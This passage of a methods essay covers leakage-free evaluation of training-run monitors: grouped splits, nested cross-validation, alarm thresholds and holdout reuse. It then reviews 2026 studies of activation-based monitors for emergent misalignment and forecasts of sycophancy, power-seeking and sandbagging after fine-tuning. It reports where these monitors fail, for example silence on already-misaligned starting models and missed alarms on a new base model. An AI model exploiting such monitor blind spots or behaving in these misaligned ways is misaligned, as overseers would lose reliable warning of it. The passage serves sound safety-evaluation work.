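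Training only on finished runs overrepresents failures, because failed runs often end early. Suppose a team starts one run a day for 90 days. A fifth of the runs fail and stop after 5 days, and the others take 30 days. By day 90, about 48 healthy runs and 17 failed ones have finished, so the apparent failure rate is 26% instead of 20%. If the team leaves out every run that started in the last 30 days, whatever its outcome, 48 healthy runs and 12 failed ones remain, and the rate is 20% again. This makes the training set slightly smaller and older.

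A date split does not guarantee that the test runs are unfamiliar, because engineers repeat old configurations. The business logs that Abb and colleagues examined similarly repeat old sequences of steps. Repeated configurations can stay in the test set if the team claims to predict whatever it will run next. If the team claims to predict future sweeps of a new design, it should also remove from the test set any run whose component includes an earlier run.

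*Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs* (2021) notes that a date split can leave one variant of a process entirely in the test data. The score from a single cut-off then depends heavily on what happened to change around that date. A team with a long history of runs can use several cut-offs, each time training on the runs that had finished by the cut-off and testing on the next batch. During development, these cut-offs must all fall before the period reserved for the final test.

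### The order of work

Many leaks occur because someone performs a reasonable step too early. The following order prevents most of them.

1. State the claim in writing, including what will be new about the runs, the observation horizon, the measure of accuracy and the baseline to beat.
2. Remove duplicate records and build the groups that the claim requires.
3. Set aside the test groups as a frozen holdout, at random or by date, before fitting any predictor.
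4. Cut every log at the horizon before computing any features from it, and drop runs that had already ended by then.
5. Fit scaling, feature selection and all other preprocessing on training runs only.
6. Choose the type of surrogate and its settings by cross-validation that keeps groups whole.
7. Set the alarm threshold on calibration runs that played no part in fitting or tuning.
8. Score the finished surrogate on the frozen holdout once. Any later revision needs a new test set.

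Naik and colleagues followed much the same order, from cleaning their data to a single final scoring.

Step 5 covers every operation that depends on the data, including filling in missing values, rejecting bad records and balancing the classes. Baygin and colleagues count all of these as part of the model. A fixed conversion of units can safely come before the split, but a software function that estimates anything from the data cannot, even with default settings. In a constructed example with features of pure noise, moving feature selection inside each training fold lowers the accuracy from 93.3% to 51.7%, close to guessing.

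### Nested cross-validation with groups

Nested cross-validation separates choosing a version of the surrogate (step 6) from estimating how well the choice works. An inner loop picks the settings, and an outer loop scores the result on groups that the inner loop never used.

Suppose the team has 30 independent sweeps, freezes 6 for the final test and reserves 4 for calibration. It divides the remaining 20 into five outer folds of four sweeps and has 20 candidate settings to compare. For each outer fold, the team

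- holds out the four sweeps of that fold;
- divides the other 16 into four inner folds of four;
- fits every candidate on 12 sweeps and scores it on the remaining four, rotating until each inner fold has been used for scoring;
- refits the candidate with the best average on all 16 sweeps;
- scores it on the four held-out sweeps.

With Kₒ outer folds, Kᵢ inner folds and L candidates, the number of fits is

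Kₒ × (Kᵢ × L + 1)

which is 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405 here. That is cheap for decision trees on tables of telemetry but expensive for a surrogate that is itself a large neural network.

Both loops must keep groups whole. If the inner loop split the 16 sweeps by run, it would favour settings that let the surrogate memorise each sweep, just as the random split of ship data favoured the largest model. The outer score would still be unbiased, but it would measure a badly chosen surrogate. The team must also repeat all preprocessing inside the loops, because nesting cannot remove leakage from feature selection that has already used every run.

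The inner search may select different settings in each of the five outer folds, so the average score across folds describes the procedure and not any one surrogate. To build the surrogate it will use, the team runs the inner search once more on all 20 sweeps. If the frozen holdout is large, the outer loop adds little, and ordinary cross-validation that keeps groups whole is enough for tuning. Nesting is most useful when there are too few groups for a holdout to give a precise score. Even a nested score becomes optimistic if the team keeps revising its list of candidates in response to it.

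The spread of scores across folds or repeated splits also understates the uncertainty, because the splits share training data. Naik and colleagues use a standard adjustment, the Nadeau-Bengio correction, which roughly doubles the width of the confidence interval for their design of ten splits with a quarter of the data held out each time. The wider interval still describes only the runs they sampled, not a new population of configurations.

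### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor usually separates healthy from failed runs better in its own training data than in new data. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on the training runs will therefore tend to give more on new runs, which is why step 7 uses separate calibration runs.

The number of calibration runs limits how well the team can control false alarms. Suppose it has n healthy calibration runs and sets the threshold at the j-th highest risk score among them. If new healthy runs come from the same population and all the runs are independent, the expected false-alarm rate is

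j / (n + 1)

With 19 healthy runs and the threshold at the highest score, the expected false-alarm rate is 1/20, or 5%. But that is an average over possible calibration sets, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. With 199 healthy runs and the threshold at the tenth highest score, the expected rate is still 5%, but the chance of exceeding 10% is below 1%. Runs from the same sweep are not independent, so 199 runs from four sweeps provide much less assurance.

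If runs are too scarce to reserve any for calibration, the team can use each development run's score from when it was held out in cross-validation. This calibration is less exact because the scores come from slightly different surrogates. In either case, the threshold is specific to one fitted surrogate. If the team refits the surrogate with the calibration runs included, the threshold may no longer give the intended rate of false alarms.

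### When a looser split is right

Holding out whole sweeps gives the surrogate less to learn from, and its score may be too low if most future runs will resemble past ones. After the final test, the team can refit the surrogate on every run, so the loss of data is partly temporary. The refitted version will probably be at least as good as the tested one, but Baygin and colleagues point out that nobody has tested it independently.

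The concern about low scores is justified when the team will have related runs. Zhao and colleagues used keyword search to choose past runs to add to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt. The added runs reduced the model's error by 42% when the search excluded the test run's own sweep and by 81% when it didn't. An engineer halfway through a sweep already has other runs from that sweep and should use them, so the 81% figure is the relevant one for that engineer. Baygin and colleagues similarly accept test data from the same hospitals as the training data if the model will be used only in those hospitals.

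A team can check how familiar its future runs will be. Lavertu and colleagues recommend taking a sample of the cases that the model will meet in use and measuring how far each is from its nearest neighbour in the training data. The team then sets the similarity threshold so that test cases are about as far from the training data as the sampled cases are. For training runs, it could compare the configuration of each run from the past few months with the most similar earlier configuration. A date split reproduces the usual mixture of familiar and unfamiliar runs without any threshold, as long as the team's habits don't change.

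Separate scores for known and new sweeps are more useful if the mixture of the two is likely to change. Suppose the average error is 0.02 nats for runs from known sweeps and 0.08 for runs from new ones. If 70% of future runs will come from known sweeps, the expected error is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.038 nats. Someone who expects only new sweeps can use the 0.08 figure, whereas a single average of 0.038 would understate their expected error.

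A result from a looser split needs a label with three facts: what was new about the test runs, what related data the surrogate had, and how many independent units the test covered. For the 24 runs above, a suitable label would be "error on new seeds; training data include other seeds of all 6 configurations". The label "accuracy on held-out runs" would also be true, but many readers would think it referred to new configurations.

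## How can the held-out runs stay independent, and how can a leak be found?

A frozen holdout gives an unbiased score only while nobody uses its results to make further choices. If a team keeps revising its surrogate in response to those results, it will have chosen the final version partly because that version happened to do well on the test runs.

### Fifty worthless monitors

Take 36 independent test runs, of which 18 failed, and 50 monitors that guess at random. The number of runs that one monitor classifies correctly has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of √(36 × ½ × ½) = 3. Its accuracy therefore has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3/36 = 0.083. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so

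expected best accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 2.25 × 0.083 ≈ 0.69

A monitor that only guesses has a 1.4% chance of getting at least 25 of the 36 runs right if the team picked it in advance. The best of 50 such monitors has about a 50% chance. With 360 runs, the expected accuracy of the best of the 50 falls to 0.56.

Real versions of a surrogate resemble one another, so picking the best of 50 inflates the test score less than picking the best of 50 independent guesses would. The inflation is still large in small samples. When Roth cut real datasets to 50 rows, picking the best of ten model versions on the test data raised the AUC by 0.115, compared with 0.048 for 1,000 rows.

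Combining the guesses that scored well on a test set can inflate the score more than picking the best one. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on competition leaderboards in which someone submits random guesses, keeps those that got more than half right, and submits their majority vote. In the example above, a majority vote of the monitors that got more than 18 runs right would be correct on about three quarters of the same 36 runs, but on only about half of any new ones. With k guesses and n test cases, the inflation from this attack grows like √(k/n), while picking the single best guess adds only about √(log k / n). A researcher who combines the versions that did well on the test runs does the same thing by accident.

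Even a large test set can fail when used this way. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases with random labels and 10,000 random features. They kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a simple classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data.

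Repeated scoring does not always cause this much trouble. Blum and Hardt examined a prediction contest hosted by Kaggle in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public scores, based on 3,600 cases, were close to the scores on a separate private set. Blum and Hardt suggest that people learn little about a holdout if they use it only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best.

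### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the developers and the holdout. The developers have full access to the training data. They can ask about any average of values between 0 and 1, such as a monitor's accuracy. For each question, the program:

1. computes the average on the training data and on the holdout;
2. compares the difference between the two with a threshold T plus random noise;
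3. returns the training average if the difference is below the noisy threshold, so the developers learn only that the two roughly agree;
4. otherwise returns the holdout average plus noise, subtracts one from a budget B, and draws new noise for the threshold;
5. stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any single holdout case, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that developers who see only such answers are unlikely to overfit the holdout by much, even if each question depends on earlier answers. In their simulation with random labels, Thresholdout estimated the accuracy to within about 0.04.

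The guarantee requires far more data than any collection of training runs holds. For 50 questions, an error below 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.3 million independent cases. That is a worst case, and the simulation worked with 10,000 cases and less noise than the proof requires. But 36 runs are too few under any settings. A monitor's accuracy on 36 runs has a standard deviation of up to 0.083 from chance alone, so the threshold would have to be around 0.2 to keep chance differences from using up the budget. Thresholdout would then usually return the training accuracy of 0.85 for a monitor whose holdout accuracy is 0.70.

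Flexible surrogates often fit their training runs almost perfectly, so nearly every question would reveal a large difference between the training and held-out scores and use up some of the budget. The theorem also holds if the first estimate isn't the training score, so a team could instead supply the score from a cross-validation that keeps each group of runs in one fold.

### The Ladder

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, reveals a score only when it is a clear improvement. It handles each new submission as follows:

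1. Compute its error on the holdout.
2. If this is lower than the best published error by more than a fixed step, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step. It becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

A random guess that doesn't beat the best score so far reveals almost nothing, and beating that score gets harder each time. Only about log k of k random submissions improve on it, which leaves little for a majority vote to exploit. The drawback is that developers get no score for most versions, so they can't see how much worse the surrogate becomes when they remove a feature.

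The step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from the data. This version publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of test cases and s is the standard deviation, across those cases, of the difference between the two submissions' errors. Suppose an old and a new monitor disagree on six of 36 runs. If the new one is right on four of the six, its error is lower by 2/36 = 0.056. The improvement must exceed 0.068, so the Ladder repeats the old score. If the new one is right on five, the improvement is 0.111 and must exceed 0.066, so the Ladder publishes the new score. The rule roughly corresponds to a significance test at the 15% level, and Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic.

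The fixed-step Ladder has a proven guarantee, but keeping the error below 0.1 for 50 submissions with 95% confidence takes more than 30,000 independent cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one person can use several accounts, the necessary test set grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same concern applies to engineers who each have their own Ladder and share what they learn.

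With few runs, a team does better to ask very few questions and get only yes-or-no answers. Dwork and colleagues prove a bound that is useful even for 36 runs. A monitor that guesses has a 0.06% chance of classifying at least 28 of them correctly. Suppose the team asks only whether each monitor reaches 28. Five answers have at most 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, so they can lead the team to at most 32 different sixth monitors. The chance that a guessing monitor passes on the sixth attempt is therefore at most 32 × 0.06%, or about 1.9%. The drawback is that a useful monitor with a true accuracy of 0.70 would usually fall short of 28.

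*The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends that researchers use methods for repeated analysis to develop hypotheses, then confirm them on a separate holdout before publication.

### Controlling access to the holdout

Organisational rules work with any number of runs, and each one blocks a different kind of mistake.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A manifest with a hash of every test log | Unnoticed changes to the test set, such as dropping an awkward run | Leaks that existed when the team froze the set |
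| Restricted access to outcomes | Fitting or tuning on test outcomes | Learning from the scores themselves |
| A preregistered endpoint | Choosing the metric, horizon or exclusions after seeing the results | Leaks in the data or features |
| A logged count of evaluations | Presenting the best of 50 attempts as the only one | Informal looks at plots or logs |
| Fresh runs made after the predictor is fixed | Any use of test outcomes in building the predictor | Runs that closely repeat old ones |

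A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Zhao and colleagues froze their pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning test sets with hashes before evaluating any model. For runs uploaded by individual developers, they instead fixed the selection rule in advance. A team should also hash the surrogate, its preprocessing code and its alarm threshold, because changing any of these can alter the result.

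Teams can restrict access to the test outcomes by having a server or a colleague outside the project hold them and return only scores. Developers should receive each test run's telemetry only up to the observation horizon, since the rest of the log contains the outcome. Kaggle withholds the test labels, using one part for public scores during the competition and the other for the final ranking. Teams with enough runs can divide their holdout the same way.

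Preregistering an endpoint means recording the main measure of success before anyone sees the results. Roth compared two methods on 100 datasets using six common metrics, and the choice of metric changed which method won on 31% of the datasets. A team that registers one metric can't switch to another afterwards. This mattered in the drone audit, where several secondary results looked better than the main one.

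The evaluation log should include failed and abandoned attempts and those requested by scripts. Readers can then take into account whether a team reporting an accuracy of 0.69 tried one monitor or 50.

Fresh runs protect best against leakage, because their outcomes did not exist when the team built the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues had 129 runs created after they had trained their small language model. The model's skill was 0.72 on these runs, versus 0.69 on the original pretraining tests and 0.61 on the original fine-tuning tests. The new runs were probably about as hard as the old ones, since a curve-fitting method that uses no past runs scored 0.64 on them and 0.62 on the original tests. Leakage therefore does not seem to explain the small model's original scores.

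A team that makes its own fresh runs should choose their configurations before it sees the surrogate's forecasts, or it might favour easy cases.

### A leak in a study of deleted code

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) gives a detailed account of finding a leak. The study follows 32.5 million lines of code in 120 software projects. Its models use features available when a line was added to predict how soon a programmer will remove it. Like checkpoints, lines come in groups. A commit (a saved set of changes) can add hundreds of lines, and a later commit can delete them together.

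An early model that predicted which lines would disappear within 90 days had an AUC of 0.92. Gurov distrusted this because nothing in the study's other models explained such a high score. The split kept each file's lines together, but lines from the same commit could fall on both sides. Gurov then changed only the split. The table gives the concordance, the share of line pairs that the model ranks in the correct order of removal. Guessing gives 0.5.

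| What the split separates | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| Files | 0.83 |
| Deletion events | 0.77 |
| Commits that added the lines | about 0.75 |
| Directories | about 0.75 |
| Past and future | 0.72 |

The features contained nothing from the future, but the training and test lines shared outcomes. Gurov first blamed mass deletions. In one test period, the 100 largest deletions accounted for 44% of the lines deleted within a year. But keeping every deletion event on one side of the split lowered the concordance only to 0.77. Splitting by the commit that added the lines lowered it to about 0.75, even though deletion events could still span both sides. Gurov concluded that the main leak came from lines that were added together. The evidence is moderate, because the two scores are close and the groups overlap, with two thirds of the lines from one commit that later disappear doing so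 together.

Even 0.72 is too high as a general estimate, because it comes from a single half-year. Across five cut-off dates, training on the past and testing on the future gave scores from 0.55 to 0.72, with an average of 0.63. The size of the leak also depends on the outcome being predicted. Concordance fell by 0.11 between the file split and the forward test for removal, but by 0.06 for small revisions.

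### Tests for a suspected leak

A team can apply the same method to training runs by refitting its surrogate with the data split by checkpoint, then by run, configuration, sweep and source. A sharp drop in accuracy between two levels suggests that the surrogate was using information that the training and test data shared under the finer split. The team should also report a simple baseline's error for each split, in case the test runs became harder to predict. This test misses leaks that are present in every split, such as a feature computed from data after the horizon or a language model trained on the test logs. A drop is also not evidence of leakage if the coarser split tests a kind of generalization that the team doesn't claim.

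Grouping test runs by their similarity to the nearest training run can reveal a leak without any refitting. If the surrogate's error rises with distance from the training data and the baseline's error does not, near-copies of training runs probably account for part of the score. Lavertu and colleagues compute this similarity for every test peptide, which also checks the split itself. They found that a standard clustering tool could put very similar peptides in different clusters, which allowed them to land on both sides of the split. The method depends on the choice of similarity measure, because two runs trained on the same text can look unrelated if the comparison covers only learning rate and batch size.

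A team can also train a classifier to predict which run a checkpoint comes from, using the same features as the surrogate. With 20 equally represented runs, guessing would be right 5% of the time. Much higher accuracy shows that the surrogate could memorise run averages, but not that it does. In the gait experiments, a method that only repeated the last observed value identified patients well above chance, yet its score was hardly inflated. Recognising old runs is harmless if all the test runs are new. Low accuracy is only weak reassurance, since a different classifier might identify the runs more easily.

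A more direct test compares the surrogate with a lookup that receives only the name of the run or sweep and returns the average outcome of the training records with that name. If the lookup scores 0.78 and the full surrogate scores 0.80, the telemetry adds little under that split. When each group is entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, the lookup has no matching records, so if it finds matches and beats the baseline, the split has failed. This comparison can miss a leak in the telemetry, because the lookup doesn't use telemetry.

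Results from a predictor that sees only the configuration are harder to interpret, because the configuration is legitimate information. They show how much of the score a team could have achieved before training began. To find out what telemetry adds, Naik and colleagues left out the configuration settings and tested whether gradient statistics and weight growth improve predictions beyond what the loss and accuracy curves alone allow. Zhao and colleagues ran a related check on AI research agents, using progress curves that track each agent's best score so far. They asked language models to forecast the median final score of all runs on a task. The error was four to five times as large with only the task description as with the early curves, so recognising the task could not explain the more accurate forecasts.

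If a team suspects that particular records leak information about the test runs, it can delete them and retrain the model. Zhao and colleagues found 22 records linked to test runs in their training pools. Removing them and retraining the small model changed its skill on the pretraining and fine-tuning tests by at most 0.022. This method can rule out an effect only from links that someone has found.

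Reading the most successful predictions also helps. In a draft of Gurov's study, 80% of the forty lines with the highest predicted risk were later revised, compared with 15% of forty random lines. But 37 of the forty high-risk lines were obvious cases, such as leftover debugging output and overlong lines. A training monitor's best alarms might all come from one sweep, or from runs that had already visibly failed.

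### Intervals that count independent units

A drop in score between two splits means little without an interval that reflects the number of independent groups. One way to compute the interval is to resample whole groups. If the test set has 20 sweeps, we draw 20 at random with replacement, include all the runs of each, and compute the score. We repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Zhao and colleagues resample lineages this way.

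Ignoring the groups can make results look far more certain than they are. When Gurov allowed for correlation within projects, the intervals for 15 effects on line removal became 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only six effects remained significant.

Resampling works poorly with very few groups. Four sweeps allow only 35 distinct resamples, and the resulting interval tends to be too narrow. With so few groups, the team should report each sweep's score separately and check how much the overall result changes when it leaves one sweep out. At one of Gurov's cut-off dates, a single project supplied more than a third of the deleted test lines. Without that project, concordance for deletion fell from 0.68–0.69 to 0.59–0.61.

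The Nadeau-Bengio correction allows for the overlap between the training sets of repeated splits. If J splits give scores with variance s², it replaces the usual variance of their mean, s²/J, with

corrected variance = (1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training cases. For the ten splits of Naik and colleagues, the factor is 0.1 + 0.33 = 0.43 instead of 0.1, which is why their intervals roughly double in width. Adding more splits reduces only the first term.

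Even corrected intervals can be too narrow. In Roth's comparison on 1,761 datasets, ordinary 95% intervals from cross-validation contained the score on a large separate test set only 57–61% of the time. With the Nadeau-Bengio correction, they contained it about 76% of the time. A cruder interval, which uses the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing by the square root of the number of folds, contained it about 87% of the time. None of these methods removes the bias caused by having related runs on both sides of a split.

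Surrogates often have random seeds of their own, so a team may fit several and test each on the same runs. Run effects and seed effects are then crossed, because every seed meets every run. With R runs and S surrogate seeds, the variance of the average error is

A/R + B/S + E/(RS)

where A is the variance between runs, B the variance between surrogate seeds, and E the remaining variance. Suppose A = 36, B = 4 and E = 12, with errors in hundredths of a nat. For 12 runs and 4 seeds, the variance is 3 + 1 + 0.25 = 4.25, which gives a standard error of 2.1. Treating the 48 results as independent would give 1.0. Using 100 seeds instead of 4 reduces the true standard error only to 1.7, whereas 48 runs with 4 seeds reduce it to 1.3. To resample such data, the team draws runs and seeds separately and uses every combination of the two. If the runs come in sweeps, it draws whole sweeps.

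### What a clean record proves

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent healthy runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 22% for 12 healthy runs and 15% for the 18 in the opening example. A bound below 1% requires 299 runs without a false alarm. One false alarm among the 18 would raise their bound to 24%. The same formula applies to missed failures, so a monitor that caught all 18 failures could still miss up to 15% of new ones.

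Related runs provide less assurance. If 299 healthy runs come in sweeps of ten and the alarms within a sweep have a correlation of 0.2, they count as roughly 299/2.8, or 107, independent runs. The bound is then about 2.8%.

The bound also assumes that the team fixed the monitor and its threshold before the test. A monitor whose real false-alarm rate is 15% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 18 healthy runs. If a team tries 50 such monitors and their errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one will raise no false alarms.

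## What do published monitors of misalignment and new capabilities hold out?

Four studies from 2026 test predictors of changes that matter for safety: when a language model becomes misaligned, whether fine-tuning will misalign it, when it starts to cheat on its training task, and when it acquires a new ability. All four use test runs that were not used to fit the predictor. Depending on the study, those runs also had a new dataset, base model or configuration, or differed only in the seed, so the scores support different claims.

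### Misaligned checkpoints

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They usually measure it by having the model answer open-ended questions and another model grade the answers, which takes a lot of compute to repeat at every checkpoint. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that needs less compute and uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

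The monitor uses seven directions in activation space, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is computed before fine-tuning, as the difference between the model's average activations under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. At each checkpoint, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and measures how far the average activation has moved along each direction. A random forest, fitted separately for each base model, predicts the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if the measured share exceeds 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted share does.

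The fitting data are 48 runs, which cover four base models (7 to 9 billion parameters), four datasets and three seeds. The test data are 36 runs of the same base models on three other datasets, so the runs are split by dataset. Each run has 13 checkpoints, for a total of 468 test checkpoints. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used only the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

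This split supports a claim about new fine-tuning data for a base model that the team has already calibrated. It provides much less independent evidence than a reader might expect from 468 checkpoints, especially about false alarms. Only 12 of the 36 runs stayed below 6% throughout, and all 12 used evil_numbers, a dataset of number sequences. Nghiem and colleagues state that every run on that dataset stayed benign, and four models with three seeds each account for all 12. The other 24 runs, on two datasets of bad advice, all became dangerous. A rule that flagged advice data and ignored number sequences would therefore have classified all 36 runs correctly.

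The benign runs were also easy, since a monitor that used only the overall size of the change in activations raised no false alarms on them either. There were only 12 such runs, all on one dataset, so the true false-alarm rate on benign runs could still be 22% or more. These runs supply 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The other 95 come from runs that later became dangerous, and all five false alarms are among those 95, a rate of 5.3%.

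Nghiem and colleagues filled part of this gap with a further experiment. They took a dataset of answers that endorse reckless sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They fine-tuned the four models on each version, for 24 runs in total. The unchanged monitors missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised 2 false alarms among 216 safe ones. None of the 12 benign runs triggered an alarm at its last checkpoint. This is better evidence than the evil_numbers runs because both versions use the same prompts, so a monitor cannot infer the outcome from the prompts' subject. The monitor was weakest on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

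The monitor gives almost no advance warning. In four of the 24 dangerous runs in the main test, the first alarm came before measured misalignment crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four, so the median lead time was 0 steps. The failure monitors that Zhao and colleagues tested had to raise the alarm before the failure, which is harder, so the two studies' error rates are not comparable. Nghiem and colleagues present their monitor mainly as a way to decide, using little compute, which checkpoints need a full evaluation.

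### How the monitor's settings were chosen

A split by dataset can still leak if the test results influenced the settings. Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer by adding each trait direction to the base model's activations and measuring how strongly the model's answers changed. For three of the models, they used the layer with the strongest effect. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they chose layer 16 even though layer 14 had a slightly stronger effect, because more of the answers stayed coherent at layer 16. In a later comparison of the four candidate layers, the chosen layer also gave the best test results for every model. They state that this comparison did not influence the choice, and nothing in the procedure suggests otherwise.

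They set the 6% threshold by cross-validation on the calibration runs, leaving out one seed at a time. A 5% threshold scored 0.2 points higher, but 6% missed about half as many dangerous checkpoints. This check used no test data, but it was easier than the test on new datasets because the left-out seeds had sibling runs in the training data. They chose learning rates that kept the fine-tuned models' answers coherent, and all the runs in the main test used the default rate. This choice affects which runs the results apply to but does not tune the monitor.

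Nghiem and colleagues report results for three regression methods, but their reasons for highlighting the random forest include its test results, so its 2.0% false-alarm rate may be slightly optimistic. On the calibration data, the random forest had the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on dangerous and safe checkpoints) by a narrow margin, but gradient boosting had a better AUC. On the test data, gradient boosting missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints with an 11.6% false-alarm rate, and ridge regression missed 16.6% with a 21.1% false-alarm rate.

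### Similar datasets and different models

When Nghiem and colleagues left out each calibration dataset in turn, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 98.1% in the main test. Most of the errors came from leaving out a dataset of bad medical advice. Without it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for one base model and all of them for two others. That dataset had supplied all but three of the dangerous examples for those three models. Both dangerous datasets in the main test also contain bad advice, one on finance and the other on medicine, law and security. The main test therefore shows that a monitor fitted to one kind of bad advice can recognise other kinds.

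To test the monitor on data that differed more from its training data, they regrouped the datasets afterwards and fitted it without any advice datasets. It missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, with 5.3% false alarms. The training data still included the reckless-sports data. When that was also removed, the monitor missed 68%, because the training data no longer had any dangerous examples from two of the base models. For a team that expects an unfamiliar kind of harmful data, 7.6% is a better guide to the miss rate than 1.8%, provided that the team has some dangerous runs of the same base model.

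Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor fitted to the four smaller models to two new base models with 14 billion parameters. On Phi-4, it missed no dangerous checkpoints and had 7.4% false alarms. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. Refitting it to calibration runs of that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Two models are too few to estimate how often such a transfer works.

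Changing the training method also caused problems. The main runs used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In runs that trained all the weights instead, on the same base models and test datasets, the monitor missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised no false alarms. It still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its predictions were too low. A threshold chosen with the test labels would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, a figure the paper rightly labels as diagnostic only. In runs that started from an already misaligned model, the monitor never raised an alarm, partly because it measures change from the starting point.

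They also tested runs five times as long, using a simpler monitor that takes the training step as an input. With the alarm set to go off at a predicted probability of 50%, the monitor missed no dangerous checkpoints, and its false alarm rate was at most 2.8% for any model. But the results were sensitive to this threshold. At 60%, the monitor missed 26% of dangerous checkpoints for one model, and at 40%, its false alarm rate was 25% for another. They had already used the 50% threshold on calibration data, so there is no sign that they tuned it on these runs.

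### Forecasts made before fine-tuning

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict misalignment before fine-tuning begins. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions, each about one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy or power-seeking. The answer is "yes" if fine-tuning makes the model pick the misaligned option significantly more often in 200 multiple-choice questions, and the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause. The multiple-choice answers are a stand-in for behaviour in open conversation, which the benchmark does not measure.

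Their forecaster is a logistic regression with four inputs:

- how often the failure mode appeared in the training triples;
- a language model's rating of how coherently the dataset pushes towards that failure;
- the highest such rating for any failure mode, as a measure of how broadly the dataset corrupts;
- how often the model already picks the misaligned option.

Chen and colleagues fitted it to 2,336 triples from 12 weaker models and 20 datasets, then tested it on 426 triples from five stronger models and nine other datasets. Every test triple therefore has a new model and a new dataset, but a known failure mode. The test is harder than this suggests because the harmful test data teach sycophancy or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which no training dataset was built to teach.

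In other respects, the test cases resemble the training cases. The test models include GPT-4.1, and the training models include its smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and nano. Two other test models, from the Nemotron 3 and Qwen3.5 families, also have smaller relatives in the training data. Six of the nine test datasets are versions of one public collection of conversations, UltraChat, with different amounts of sycophancy mixed in. The split supports a claim about known failure modes in stronger models and new data, but it provides little evidence about a model from an unfamiliar developer.

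The table gives the AUC on the test triples. All the language models in it are general-purpose except Inkling, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for the task.

| Forecaster | Information it receives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All four inputs | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same four inputs, plus sample data | 0.785 |
| Three frontier language models | Sample data, plus results of weaker models on the same dataset | 0.72–0.76 |
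| Logistic regression | Failure-mode frequency and the model's starting rate | 0.736 |
| Failure-mode frequency alone | No information about the dataset or model | 0.713 |
| Inkling | Sample data | 0.682 |
| Best frontier model without extra help (Claude Opus 4.6) | Sample data | 0.653 |

The third row is a demanding comparison because those forecasters saw how the test datasets had affected other models, yet the logistic regression did better without this information. The fifth row shows that much of the score comes from knowing which failures are common. Using that knowledge is legitimate, but it can't help a team choose between two datasets, since the frequency is the same for both. Within a single failure mode, a forecast based only on frequency has an AUC of 0.5 by construction. On the same measure, a version of the forecaster that also rates the data reached 0.80, and one that doesn't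 reached 0.70.

The forecaster is much less informative about differences between models, because for a fixed dataset and failure mode, the only input that varies is the model's starting rate, which has a small weight. The results are useful for judging whether a dataset is risky, but they are weak evidence that the forecaster can predict which of two models the dataset will corrupt.

Chen and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The forecaster scored 0.134, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. A fairer baseline is always predicting 24.6%, the failure rate in the training triples. This would score about 0.174, so the forecaster's error is about 23% lower.

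The 426 test triples come from 27 model-dataset pairs, each supplying up to 16 triples, so there are far fewer than 426 independent cases. Chen and colleagues calculate a standard error of about 0.027 for the AUC by resampling individual triples, so it is probably too small. When they repeated the procedure with 200 random splits that held out both models and datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

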